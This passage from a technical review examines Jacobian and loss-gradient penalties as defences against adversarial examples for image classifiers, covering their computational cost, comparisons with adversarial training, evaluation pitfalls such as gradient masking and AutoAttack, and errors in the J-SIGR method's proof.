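For one image, training minimises L + (λ/2) · ‖J‖², so each update needs the derivative of this sum with respect to every parameter. Ordinary backpropagation supplies the first part. For a parameter θₘ, the penalty contributes λ times

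Σₖ Σᵢ Jₖᵢ · ∂²zₖ / ∂xᵢ∂θₘ

The update therefore differentiates twice, first with respect to the input and then with respect to the parameters.

A network with one input, one hidden unit and one output shows what this involves. Let z = a · φ(bx), where φ is the activation function. Then J = a · b · φ′(bx), and the derivative of ½J² with respect to the weight b is

J · [ a · φ′(bx) + a · b · x · φ″(bx) ]

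The last term contains the curvature of the activation function, which is zero for ReLU except at its kink.

Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, introduced a practical way to train with such terms. They wanted better accuracy on new data, and adversarial examples were not yet a concern. Their penalty was the squared length of the loss gradient. Flake and Pearlmutter, in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights*, give a more general procedure, which needs four passes through the network to penalise the gradient of any fixed weighted sum u · z of the outputs:

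1. A forward pass computes the outputs and stores the intermediate values.
2. A backward pass computes the gradient of u · z with respect to the input, g = Jᵀu.
3. A second forward pass computes how fast each intermediate value changes as the input moves along g.
4. A second backward pass computes how fast the parameter gradients of u · z change along g, which is exactly the derivative of ½‖g‖² with respect to the parameters.

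The extra passes take about as long as ordinary ones, so training with the penalty takes a fixed multiple of the usual time, regardless of network size. Current software carries out the equivalent steps automatically, as long as every operation in the first backward pass is differentiable.

### One backward pass per class

A backward pass starts from a single number, so it yields one row of J or one weighted sum of rows. The exact Jacobian norm needs all K rows. Etmann (2019) notes in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* that computing all of them multiplies the time for double backpropagation by K.

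Penalising one gradient adds about three passes to the two of an ordinary update. Penalising the exact norm therefore adds about 30 passes for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and about 3,000 for the thousand classes of ImageNet. Ten-step PGD training takes 22 passes in total, fewer than the exact penalty needs even with ten classes. With activations such as ReLU, φ″ is zero, and Etmann gives an algorithm that uses this to save up to a third of the computation. ImageNet would still need the equivalent of about 2,000 passes per update.

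Jakubovitz and Giryes describe the overhead of their method as one additional backpropagation step, but their penalty uses the gradients of all K logits. They compare it with a penalty on the differences between every pair of rows, which has 45 terms for ten classes and 4,950 for a hundred. They left that method out of their tests on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class version of CIFAR-10, because it took too long. The number of pairs exaggerates the necessary work, however, since the squared lengths of all the differences add up to

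K · ‖J‖² − ‖J₁ + … + J_K‖²

which needs only the K rows and their sum.

Other researchers have avoided the full Jacobian by penalising each layer separately. *DREG* (2026) weights the squared length of each neuron's incoming weights by the squared slope of its activation, so the penalty needs only an ordinary forward pass. Hoffman and colleagues point out, however, that making every layer insensitive restricts a network more than limiting the sensitivity of the network as a whole. They cite several papers in which layer-wise penalties lowered clean accuracy or gave little robustness.

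### The random-projection estimate

Hoffman and colleagues replace the K rows with one random weighted sum of them. Let v be a list of K random numbers, scaled to length 1, with every direction equally likely. The weighted sum vJ is the gradient of the single number v · z, so one backward pass computes it. Its squared length is

‖vJ‖² = Σₖ Σₗ vₖ vₗ (Jₖ · Jₗ)

Now average over all possible v. For two different classes, vₖvₗ is positive as often as negative, and those terms average to zero. For k = l, the average of vₖ² is 1/K, because the K squares have the same average and add up to 1. What remains is ‖J‖²/K, so

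‖J‖² = K · E[ ‖vJ‖² ]

In the earlier three-class example, the gradients are (3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0), and the squared norm is 25. The estimate is 3 × 9 = 27 if v selects only the first row, 3 × 16 = 48 if it selects only the second, and 0 if it selects only the third. The average of these three estimates is 25.

During training, the algorithm draws a vector of K standard normal numbers for each image and divides it by its length to get v. It sums v · z over the batch and differentiates the total with respect to the images, which gives vJ for every image in one backward pass. It then multiplies the squared length of each vJ by K, averages over the batch, and backpropagates through the result to update the parameters. It can also repeat the projection with several draws of v and average the results.

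A single projection gives a noisy estimate. Hoffman and colleagues prove that its variance is at most 2(K − 1)/(K + 2) times the square of the true value, so the standard deviation can reach 122% of the true value for ten classes and 141% for a thousand. The error is largest when all the Jacobian's rows are parallel, and zero when they are perpendicular and equal in length. Averaging over a batch of 100 images cuts the error tenfold, to about 12% for ten classes, if the images have similar norms. The bound barely grows with the number of classes, which makes the method usable on ImageNet.

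In an MNIST experiment with batches of 100, training with one projection gave almost the same test accuracy and Jacobian norm as training with the exact penalty. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* had already used the same estimate, but without analysing its error. *ROAD* (2026) applies a similar estimate to a critic, a network that evaluates generated images, again because the exact penalty needs a backward pass for each logit.

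Hoffman and colleagues found that training with the penalty took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training for a small MNIST network and about twice as long for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They also trained ImageNet networks but reported no timings. Counting passes suggests a factor of about 2.5. Very small networks leave much of a GPU idle, which probably hides some of the extra work, so 1.3 is not a reliable estimate for large networks.

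### Finite differences

Finlay and Oberman avoid the second derivative altogether. They penalise the loss gradient, and they estimate its length by taking a short step and measuring how much the loss rises. Let d be the loss gradient scaled to length 1, and h a small distance. Then

‖∇ₓL‖² ≈ [ (L(x + h·d) − L(x)) / h ]²

One ordinary backpropagation finds d, the unit vector in the gradient's direction. The software then treats d as a constant and backpropagates through the right-hand side to get the parameter update. Treating d as a constant is harmless to first order, because turning d slightly away from the gradient's direction does not change its dot product with the gradient.

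This was about 10% faster than double backpropagation on MNIST networks and about 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. Because h is not infinitely small, the measured rise also includes some of the loss's curvature, so the penalty has the useful side effect of discouraging curvature. In principle, the same method works for the random-projection estimate, with v · z in place of the loss.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, one GPU | ImageNet, four GPUs |
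|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.1 hours | 20.3 hours |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 5.1–5.2 hours | 32.6–33.9 hours |
| Seven-step adversarial training | 10.8–12.1 hours | not run |

The ImageNet network was a ResNet-50 trained on consumer processors. The penalty added 61–67% to its training time, although Finlay and Oberman report a 50% increase in their text. They did not have time to train an ImageNet model adversarially. They compare their 33 hours with earlier projects that used dozens or hundreds of processors for more than a week, which gives little indication of how long the two methods would take on the same machine.

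### Using the penalty for only part of training

Jakubovitz and Giryes first train a network normally and add the penalty only in a second phase. On MNIST, this gave slightly higher clean accuracy than using the penalty throughout (98.44% against 98.35%), and fooling the network took a slightly larger perturbation. They don't report timings. If an update with the penalty takes 2.5 times as long as an ordinary one, using it for a tenth of the updates makes training 15% longer, compared with 150% if every update uses it.

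Another option is to apply the penalty to only some updates. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) does this with a different Jacobian norm and reports that penalising once every few updates adds negligible time.

Adversarial training can also start from an ordinary pretrained network, so a fair comparison with a Jacobian penalty starts both methods from the same point. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, did so for a Swin transformer on ImageNet. This let them train for 100 epochs instead of 300, which cut a run on eight V100 GPUs from roughly three weeks to one.

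### Comparison with cheap adversarial training

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues penalised the loss gradient, using double backpropagation, and timed three kinds of training on the same eight processors.

| Training method | Network passes per batch | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2 | 0.75 |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 5 | 1.85 |
| Three-step adversarial training | 8 | 2.94 |

The loss-gradient penalty took 63% as long as three-step adversarial training. All three methods took about 0.37 seconds per pass, so for a large network the time is roughly proportional to the number of passes. A random-projection estimate of the Jacobian norm should take about as long as the loss-gradient penalty, since both differentiate one weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows.

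Single-step adversarial training needs four passes, which would take about 1.5 seconds here, a fifth less than the penalty. Computing the penalty with finite differences does not make it faster than single-step training with FGSM, because both require a gradient, a step and a second evaluation of the network, and finite differences also need the loss at the clean image. "Free" adversarial training can take even less time. Each replay of a batch needs only the two passes of an ordinary update, so the whole run takes about as long as ordinary training if the number of epochs is reduced in proportion to the replays.

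The size of any reported saving therefore depends heavily on the baseline. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) reports that a different penalty took 12.7 seconds per epoch on MNIST, 8.7 times faster than 40-step PGD training. But three-step training would have taken only 13.4 seconds, and according to the paper, single-step methods still need less computation.

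Single-step adversarial training needs few passes, but it can collapse. In the Swin experiments, FGSM training with a random start collapsed around epoch 43, while the penalised network trained for all 100 epochs. GradAlign can prevent the collapse, but it triples the training time, to the equivalent of roughly twelve passes. Stopping early adds only the computation for regular checks with a multi-step attack. Just before it collapsed, the FGSM-trained Swin was less than a point behind the penalised one under ten-step PGD.

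Ordinary training is the fastest method in both tables but gives almost no robustness, so the methods can't be compared on training time alone. The penalised networks were also somewhat less robust than the multi-step ones at the larger ℓ∞ budgets. A penalty saves time only if it reaches the required robustness sooner than the fastest adversarial training that also reaches it.

### Memory

Backpropagation stores the intermediate values of the forward pass until the backward pass has used them. Double backpropagation must also keep the intermediate values of the first backward pass. Flake and Pearlmutter's scheme stores a second quantity for each original one, so memory use roughly doubles. PGD training takes more time but needs little extra memory, because it can discard the stored values after each attack step. A poor implementation of double backpropagation can use even more memory. *Chainer*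 (2019) describes how circular references between stored values can keep them in memory after they are no longer needed.

The exact Jacobian norm needs even more memory if the software holds the computations for all K rows at once. Jakubovitz and Giryes reduced their batches from 128 images on CIFAR-10 to 96 on CIFAR-100. They also had to cut the batch from 500 images to 50 on MNIST when they penalised the Jacobian of the network's second-to-last layer, which has 1,024 outputs, instead of the final layer, which has 10. For a single gradient, the extra memory seems manageable even in a large network, since Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used slightly larger batches with the penalty than with adversarial training.

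### The penalty weight and clean accuracy

The weight λ is hard to carry over between experiments. Hoffman and colleagues penalise the squared norm and use λ = 0.01 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but values between 0.0001 and 0.001 on ImageNet. Jakubovitz and Giryes penalise the norm without squaring it and use 0.1 on MNIST, 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and 0.02 on CIFAR-100. A suitable λ also depends on the scale of the pixel values. Dividing them by 0.225, as is common in ImageNet preprocessing, makes the squared norm about twenty times smaller if one differentiates with respect to the preprocessed values.

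Too large a penalty weight lowers clean accuracy. In the extreme case, the network ignores its input, so its Jacobian is zero but it is useless as a classifier. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) reports that even a classifier whose Jacobian is zero only around the training images performs worse. The table gives clean accuracy with and without a penalty in several experiments.

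| Experiment | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues, MNIST, Jacobian | 98.9% | 99.0% |
| Hoffman and colleagues, CIFAR-10, Jacobian | 76.8% | 75.4% |
| Jakubovitz and Giryes, CIFAR-10, Jacobian, λ = 0.5 | 88.8% | 89.2% |
| Jakubovitz and Giryes, CIFAR-10, Jacobian, λ = 5 | 88.8% | 81.5% |
| Finlay and Oberman, CIFAR-10, loss gradient (ℓ1), λ = 1 | 95.6% | 91.0% |
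| Finlay and Oberman, ImageNet (top five guesses), loss gradient (ℓ2), λ = 1 | 93.1% | 89.7% |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, ImageNet, loss gradient (ℓ1) | 84.2% | 77.8% |

Mild Jacobian penalties barely reduce clean accuracy, but strong ones reduce it by several points. Adversarial training reduces it by at least as much. It lowered the Swin transformer's clean accuracy to 77.2%, and that of Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 network to 83.7% at a budget of 8/255. A larger penalty weight λ does not always make a network more robust. In Jakubovitz and Giryes's CIFAR-10 tests, the perturbation needed to fool the network grew until λ reached 2 but was smaller at 5.

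Searching for a good λ also adds computation. The threat model sets the perturbation budget for adversarial training, but λ has to be found by trial. Five full training runs with a five-pass penalty take a total of 25 passes per batch, more than one run of ten-step PGD training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues reduced the computation by fine-tuning one penalised network for 30 epochs at each value of λ instead of training a new one every time. Raising λ from 1.2 to 1.4 increased robust accuracy by almost a percentage point and lowered clean accuracy by about one and a half. They also found that strong penalties made training crash unless they used an adaptive optimiser and a very low initial learning rate.

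## Small-image experiments with Jacobian and gradient penalties

Researchers first used small images to test whether Jacobian and gradient penalties, which take less computation than adversarial training, make networks robust. Between 2017 and 2019, three teams reported that a penalty protected small networks about as well as adversarial training, or better. All three compared their penalty with weak forms of adversarial training, and their attacks were often weak too. A fourth team used stronger attacks, but its defence failed almost completely when Croce and Hein tested it with AutoAttack in 2020.

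### Gradient penalties and transferred attacks

In *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested Drucker and Le Cun's penalty on the squared length of the loss gradient as a defence. They trained networks with two convolutional layers on MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and notMNIST (letters in many typefaces). For each dataset they compared an undefended network, one with defensive distillation, one trained on FGSM perturbations with a budget of 0.3, and one trained with the penalty. They computed FGSM perturbations on each network and applied them to all four, which gave both white-box and transferred results.

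The penalised network kept much more accuracy than the undefended and distilled ones under perturbations from the other networks. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better for perturbations up to 0.3, its training budget, and the penalty was generally better for larger ones. This comparison favours the penalty somewhat, because Ross and Doshi-Velez chose its weight λ by accuracy on transferred FGSM examples.

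Ross and Doshi-Velez concede that the penalised networks "seem vulnerable to white-box attacks", and perturbations computed on these networks fooled all the others equally well. On SVHN, they also trained a network with both the penalty and adversarial training. It was the most robust to white-box attacks and to perturbations from unpenalised surrogates, but neither it nor any other network withstood perturbations from the network trained with only the penalty. An attacker could therefore get past the defence by training a penalised surrogate.

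Such perturbations may transfer well because they start to change what the picture shows. Ross and Doshi-Velez tested this with 11 people, whereas later surveys of adversarially trained models did not include human tests. Participants saw images that an attack had altered so that a network would classify them as a chosen wrong digit, and named the label they found most plausible. For MNIST, the attack was JSMA, which changes the most influential pixels one or two at a time. Participants chose the attacker's label for 16.4% of the images made on the penalised network, 2.0% of those made on the undefended one, and none of those made on the distilled one. On SVHN, with a multi-step attack, the figures were 46.3%, 40.0% and 1.7%. This small pilot study did not include an adversarially trained network, but it suggests that some of the penalised network's errors were reasonable readings of an altered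 digit.

Ross and Doshi-Velez did not report accuracy under multi-step attacks. Chan, Tay and colleagues later trained a CIFAR-10 network with the same kind of penalty and attacked it at 8/255 (*Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness*, 2019). Its accuracy was 28.3% under FGSM, 0.05% under five-step PGD and 0% under ten-step PGD. However, its clean accuracy was 95.7%, slightly above the undefended network's 95.0%, so the penalty may have been too weak to have much effect. In Finlay and Oberman's CIFAR-10 experiment, a stronger penalty lowered clean accuracy by almost five points.

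### Jacobian penalties and weak adversarial training

Jakubovitz and Giryes compared several defences using DeepFool. The table gives the average size of the perturbation that fooled each network, as a percentage of the image's ℓ2 norm.

| Training method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 20.7% | 1.21% |
| Adversarial training | 22.4% | 1.23% |
| Loss-gradient penalty | 23.4% | 1.43% |
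| Penalty on differences between Jacobian rows | 29.0% | 2.08% |
| Jacobian penalty | 34.2% | 3.42% |
| Jacobian penalty and adversarial training | 36.3% | 6.03% |

The Jacobian penalty clearly beat adversarial training here, but adversarial training had almost no effect on CIFAR-10. Jakubovitz and Giryes used the early adversarial training recipe of Goodfellow and colleagues and did not compare their method with PGD training. The table is therefore weak evidence of how the penalty compares with adversarial training done well.

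Combining the two methods on CIFAR-10 raised the required perturbation by 4.82 percentage points, about twice the sum of their separate gains. The penalty may have made the training attack more effective by keeping gradients steadier near each image. Andriushchenko and Flammarion later found that penalising the loss gradient stops FGSM training from collapsing at 8/255, which is consistent with this explanation.

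Two other results are hard to reconcile with the theory. Linearised robustness depends on the differences between Jacobian rows, so penalising those differences should be more direct than penalising the whole norm, but it worked less well. Different penalty weights could explain this. Jakubovitz and Giryes also tried penalising the Jacobian at perturbed images and at points where its norm was largest. Both worked less well than penalising it at clean images, even though a robustness guarantee would need small derivatives throughout the neighbourhood around each image. They left the reason to future work.

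The Jacobian penalty also gave the highest accuracy under FGSM on both datasets. Under JSMA it was best on CIFAR-10, but the loss-gradient penalty was better on MNIST. Jakubovitz and Giryes did not use PGD. DeepFool uses ratios of margins to gradients, so rescaling the logits does not distort its results. But the perturbation it finds may be longer than the shortest one that works, so the distances in the table are upper bounds on the minimum distances.

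Hoffman and colleagues used two stronger attacks, PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the shortest perturbation that changes the network's answer. They penalised the Jacobian of a small MNIST network and two CIFAR-10 networks, including a ResNet-18. On MNIST, the penalised network did best under random noise and kept more accuracy than an adversarially trained one under both attacks. Combining the two methods helped further against the attacks. On CIFAR-10, the penalty helped against noise and the Carlini–Wagner attack, but the PGD results were mixed when they combined it with adversarial training.

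Adversarial training was again at a disadvantage, because Hoffman and colleagues trained with much smaller perturbations than they tested. Their FGSM training used random budgets of at most 0.01, or less than 3 levels out of 255, but their PGD attack could change pixels by up to 32 levels on MNIST and 16 on CIFAR-10. Awad and colleagues' ImageNet models also did poorly when the attack budget was many times the training budget.

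Hoffman and colleagues also measured how other training techniques affect the Jacobian norm. On CIFAR-10, the average norm was 115 with no regularisation, 29 with weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights) and 4 with the Jacobian penalty. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, increased clean accuracy from 76.8% to 80.7% but raised the norm to 184, so a network can become more accurate on clean images and also more sensitive to small changes.

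RobustBench's main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, which uses an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, has AutoAttack results for 99 networks. None of them is from these two teams, so the robustness of the teams' networks under that test remains uncertain.

### The robust generalisation gap with 1,000 training images

In their MNIST experiment with 1,000 training images, Wu and Li also tested whether the benefit of a Jacobian penalty carries over to new images. They measured the robust generalisation gap, which is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set. For ℓ∞ attacks, they penalised the sum of the absolute values of the Jacobian's entries instead of its squared Frobenius norm.

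| Attack | Penalised quantity after training | Robust accuracy, training images | Robust accuracy, test images | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, budget 0.5 | 1,280 (no penalty) | 81.8% | 69.2% | 12.6 |
| ℓ2, budget 0.5 | 10.3 | 100% | 86.7% | 13.3 |
| ℓ2, budget 0.5 | 3.1 | 98.9% | 87.6% | 11.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.03 | 2,289 (no penalty) | 84.7% | 70.3% | 14.4 |
| ℓ∞, budget 0.03 | 138.9 | 100% | 87.2% | 12.8 |
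| ℓ∞, budget 0.03 | 76.7 | 99.7% | 88.7% | 11.0 |

Under ℓ2 attacks, the squared norm fell by a factor of more than 100 and the gap grew slightly. Wu and Li explain that the unpenalised network has a fairly small gap partly because the attack also fools it on many training images. The gap is therefore a poor guide to the penalty's benefit. Robust test accuracy is a better one, and it rose by about 18 points in both experiments.

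The strongest penalty reduced the gap between training and test images for both kinds of attack, but only by 1.3 and 3.4 points, even though the Jacobian norm on the training images was much smaller. Wu and Li tested only with PGD, on small budgets, so it is unclear how much of the 18-point gain would remain under a stronger attack.

### JARN: training gradients to look like images

Robust networks tend to have loss gradients that resemble the input image. Chan and colleagues asked whether, conversely, training a network to have image-like gradients would make it robust. They called their method Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks (JARN), using "Jacobian" to mean the loss gradient. The method passes the gradient at each training image through a small layer that adjusts its range of values, then feeds the result to a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish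 adjusted gradients from real images, while the classifier learns both to classify and to fool the discriminator.

JARN also adds random noise to the training images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, Chan and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and compared JARN with networks trained with noise alone, with FGSM, and with seven-step PGD. The table gives accuracy on clean and attacked images.

| Training method | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
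|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 95.0% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random noise | 94.0% | 67.4% | 44.6% | 19.7% | 7.5% |
| FGSM | 91.7% | 94.5% | 0.25% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| JARN | 93.9% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.3% | 56.2% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| JARN and FGSM | 84.8% | 65.7% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 46.7% |

Under FGSM, JARN did no better than random noise. It did better under PGD, but its accuracy roughly halved each time the number of steps doubled. Going from 10 to 20 steps changed the PGD-trained network's accuracy by only 1.4 points. There was no reason to think JARN's accuracy would stop falling at 20 steps.

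Croce and Hein measured 0.26% accuracy for JARN under AutoAttack at the same budget. Their improved version of PGD reduced accuracy to 2.06% even with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. JARN's gradients could therefore be used to find adversarial examples, but the original attack had not followed them far enough. The gradient-free Square Attack left accuracy at 71.43%, so it would have missed the problem on its own.

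The result seems to apply to the version of JARN that Chan and colleagues trained without adversarial examples, because the tested network had a clean accuracy of 93.79%, close to the 93.9% they reported. Croce and Hein used the original networks when available and otherwise retrained them with the released code. The combination of JARN and FGSM has no RobustBench entry, so the evidence for its apparent advantage over seven-step PGD training comes from the attacks in the table.

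On MNIST, Chan and colleagues reported 98.1% accuracy for JARN under 40-step PGD with a budget of 0.3. The most robust MNIST network in Croce and Hein's evaluation had 93.96% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same budget. Given the CIFAR-10 results, JARN's 98.1% is hard to trust without a stronger test.

### What AutoAttack changed

An ordinary PGD attack needs a suitable step size, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is. AutoAttack's version runs for 100 steps, starting with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set points, it checks whether at least three quarters of the recent steps have raised the loss. If they have not, or if the search has stalled, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far. AutoAttack counts the network as fooled on an image if any of its four attacks succeeds.

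Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers, excluding defences that use randomness. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one network. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. The PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues fell only three points, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

Using several attacks mattered because each sometimes failed badly. One CIFAR-10 defence kept 89.48% accuracy under PGD with a cross-entropy loss but 0% under PGD with a loss based on ratios of logits. On all nine MNIST networks, Square Attack alone gave lower accuracy than the original papers reported. The MNIST experiments with Jacobian and gradient penalties relied on attacks that use gradients, so their results may also overstate robustness.

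Even AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples, so RobustBench also accepts attacks designed for a particular defence and lists the lowest accuracy found. In the April 2026 standings, this puts the MeanSparse network second. Its accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an attack adapted to it.

The best CIFAR-10 network in those standings, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), has a robust accuracy of 73.71% and a clean accuracy of 93.68%. The paper used adversarial training with a very large network and 300 million additional synthetic images. Its robust accuracy is almost 30 points above that of the network of Mądry and colleagues, and much of the improvement on the leaderboard has come with larger networks and more training data. JARN is 97th of 99, barely above an undefended network with a robust accuracy of 0.0%. A penalty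 on derivatives can do much better, and the curvature penalty of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 38.50%.

### Warning signs of gradient masking

Besides transferred attacks that beat white-box ones and one-step attacks that beat multi-step ones, Athalye and colleagues, and Carlini and colleagues in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), recommend checking for two other results that a properly working attack should not produce:

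- **Accuracy stays up when the budget is unlimited.** The attacker could then replace the image with a picture of something else, so any remaining accuracy shows that the attack has failed.
- **Random search beats gradient-based attacks.** This suggests that adversarial examples are nearby but the gradients do not lead to them.

In one RobustBench evaluation, transferred perturbations succeeded where white-box attacks failed. The defence, which adds a block based on differential equations to an adversarially trained network, kept 71.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Accuracy fell to 64.20% when the evaluators added perturbations transferred from the original network. Croce and Hein found that random search beat gradient-based attacks on a defence with an unusual activation function. Square Attack, which uses random search, reduced accuracy to 20.44%, while each gradient-based attack left it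 above 32%.

Hoffman and colleagues' Carlini–Wagner attack could not fool a ResNet-18 on some CIFAR-10 images, however large a perturbation they allowed. They had not tuned the attack carefully, so the failures may be due more to its settings than to the network's gradients. Either way, the attack cannot have measured the true distance to the decision boundary for those images.

These signs can reveal a problem, but their absence does not prove that a network is robust. Chan and colleagues checked whether transferred attacks beat white-box ones by attacking JARN with perturbations from a PGD-trained surrogate. JARN kept 79.6% accuracy under transferred FGSM and 76.7% under transferred 20-step PGD, compared with 67.2% and 15.5% under the white-box versions. They concluded that JARN did not rely on gradient masking. But the check showed only that their white-box attacks were stronger than their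 transferred ones, and both were far too weak.

Another of their transfer results now looks suspicious. With a separately trained copy of JARN as the surrogate, transferred PGD reduced accuracy to 17.4%, almost as low as the white-box attack did. This small gap could mean that the two copies had nearly identical weaknesses, or that the white-box attack was weaker than full access allows. The AutoAttack result supports the second explanation.

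### Why transferred one-step attacks prove so little

Robust accuracy depends on the worst perturbation within the budget, but a transferred FGSM attack tests only one perturbation per image, computed from the gradient of a different network. If the target model still classifies the image correctly, other perturbations within the budget could still fool it. JARN's accuracy was 79.6% under the transferred attack and 0.26% under a thorough search.

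A penalty can improve robustness to a transferred attack by shrinking the target's gradient or by changing its direction so that it aligns less with the gradients of the surrogates in the test. The change in direction does not help against white-box attacks, and a transferred one-step attack does not show which effect caused the improvement. Ross and Doshi-Velez's experiment suggests that the change in direction contributed, because the penalised network resisted perturbations generated on the other three networks but not those generated on itself.

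## The J-SIGR study of Jacobian norms and transferred attacks

Liu and colleagues built J-SIGR by combining techniques that earlier studies on small images had tested separately: a Jacobian penalty, a loss-gradient penalty, and training gradients to look like images, as in JARN. Their 2022 preprint reports experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The revised version, *Jacobian norm with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for interpretable adversarial defense* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), appeared in *Pattern Recognition* and adds a test labelled ImageNet. The method, the derivation and most of the results are the same in both.

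The combination makes sense, because the Jacobian penalty discourages the overconfidence that a loss-gradient penalty can reward. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, J-SIGR has a reported clean accuracy of 90.1% and 57.6% accuracy under PGD, compared with 87.0% and 46.1% for PGD training. Most defences lower clean accuracy, but J-SIGR seems to beat PGD training on both measures. In a second comparison, across six network sizes, its accuracy under PGD is 10.7 to 14.8 points higher than that of PGD training. If those figures are right, and if the training used no adversarial examples, a penalty on derivatives can do better than the standard defence.

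### How the method works

J-SIGR starts from a pretrained network. For each training image x, it then does the following:

1. It adds Gaussian noise, scaled by 0.3, to get a noisy image x̂.
2. It computes the Jacobian at x̂ and passes it through a single small layer to get a saliency map M, which has one value for each value in the image.
3. It computes the Jacobian norm at the clean image x.
4. It updates the network to lower a loss with two penalties.

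With the filter treated as a fixed mask, the loss is

L(x) + λₘ · Σ_d ( 1[M_d ≤ β] · ∂L/∂x_d )² + λⱼ · ‖J(x)‖²

The term 1[M_d ≤ β] is 1 where the saliency is at or below a threshold β, and 0 elsewhere. Both weights are 0.5. The saliency map comes from training against a second network, as in JARN.

Liu and colleagues say that the filter selects the most discriminative features, but their formula exempts those features from the loss-gradient penalty, which applies only where saliency is low. This is sensible, because a classifier has to respond to the object in the picture but not to the background. However, an attacker can also change the object's pixels, and only the Jacobian penalty limits the network's sensitivity to those changes.

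Several details needed to reproduce the method are missing or unclear. Neither version gives a value for β. The loss has no term for fooling the second network, so it is unclear whether the classifier also learns to do this, as in JARN. F stands for probabilities in the definition of the Jacobian but for logits in the proof, and their derivatives can differ greatly. The introduction to the journal version also defines the saliency map differently, as the absolute gradient multiplied by the image.

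Both versions describe the method as computationally efficient, but neither reports training times. The closest measurement is for JARN, which Chan and colleagues timed at 217 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, compared with 267 for FGSM training and 704 for seven-step PGD training. J-SIGR also has to compute the Jacobian norm and the filtered loss gradient. Liu and colleagues concede in the journal version's conclusion that generating the saliency map can be inefficient on large datasets.

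### The derivation

The argument for the Jacobian penalty starts with the correct formula for linearised robustness ρ, the smallest ratio of a margin to the length of its gradient. Liu and colleagues then try to prove that the squared Jacobian norm is an upper bound on ρ. Even if that were true, it would not support the penalty, because lowering a limit on how robust a network can be does not guarantee any robustness. The useful bound is a lower bound on ρ, which rises as the norm falls.

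The claim is also false. In the earlier three-class example, ρ is 0.2 and the squared norm is 25. Multiplying all the logits by 0.05 leaves ρ at 0.2 but reduces the squared norm to 0.0625, which is smaller than ρ.

The proof goes wrong in its third step. It uses a bound from Etmann and colleagues, which limits ρ by the alignment between the image x and the gradient g of the margin, plus a term for the biases. That bound does not contain the Jacobian norm, so Liu and colleagues introduce the Jacobian by replacing the inner product of x and g with J(x) + g. As written, this sum is undefined because it adds a matrix to a vector.

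Next they treat the average of zᵀJᵀJz, where z is random Gaussian noise, as the average of ρ. To first order, zᵀJᵀJz is the squared change in the logits when z is added to the image. With noise of unit variance, its average is exactly ‖J‖², so this is a legitimate way to estimate the norm. But it measures sensitivity, whereas ρ measures distance to the boundary. The proof ends by equating average robustness with the average squared norm. Taken literally, this would mean that a network becomes more robust as its Jacobian grows, so training should raise the norm instead of penalising it.

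The correct part of the argument shows that a small Jacobian norm limits the average effect of small random noise. But an attacker does not choose perturbations at random. On CIFAR-10, a random perturbation of ℓ2 length r changes the logits by about r · ‖J‖ / √3072, because its length is spread over 3,072 directions. The Jacobian has only ten rows, so the worst perturbation of the same length changes them by at least r · ‖J‖ / √10, more than 17 times as much.

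A second inequality, numbered (8) in the preprint and (7) in the journal version, concerns how much the Jacobian changes when noise is added:

‖J(x) − J(x̂)‖² ≤ ‖J(x)‖²

This is not true in general. For F(x) = x², the derivative is 0 at x = 0 and 0.2 at x̂ = 0.1, so the right-hand side is 0 and the left-hand side is 0.04. It can also fail for piecewise linear networks, since a ReLU that switches on at 0.05 has a derivative of 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x̂ = 0.1. If it were true, it would solve most of the curvature problem, because a Jacobian that was small at the training image would have to stay small nearby.

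Because of these two errors, the proof gives no reason to expect J-SIGR to work. The method could still work without a valid proof, but the case for it depends on the experiments.

### Accuracy under white-box attacks

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the six network sizes.

| Network | PGD training, under FGSM | PGD training, under PGD | J-SIGR, under FGSM | J-SIGR, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
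| ResNet-20 | 46.4% | 39.1% | 57.6% | 53.7% |
| ResNet-32 | 50.3% | 42.1% | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| ResNet-44 | 48.2% | 40.8% | 58.6% | 55.4% |
| ResNet-56 | 48.8% | 40.1% | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| ResNet-20, 1.5 times as wide | 49.6% | 42.1% | 55.8% | 55.2% |
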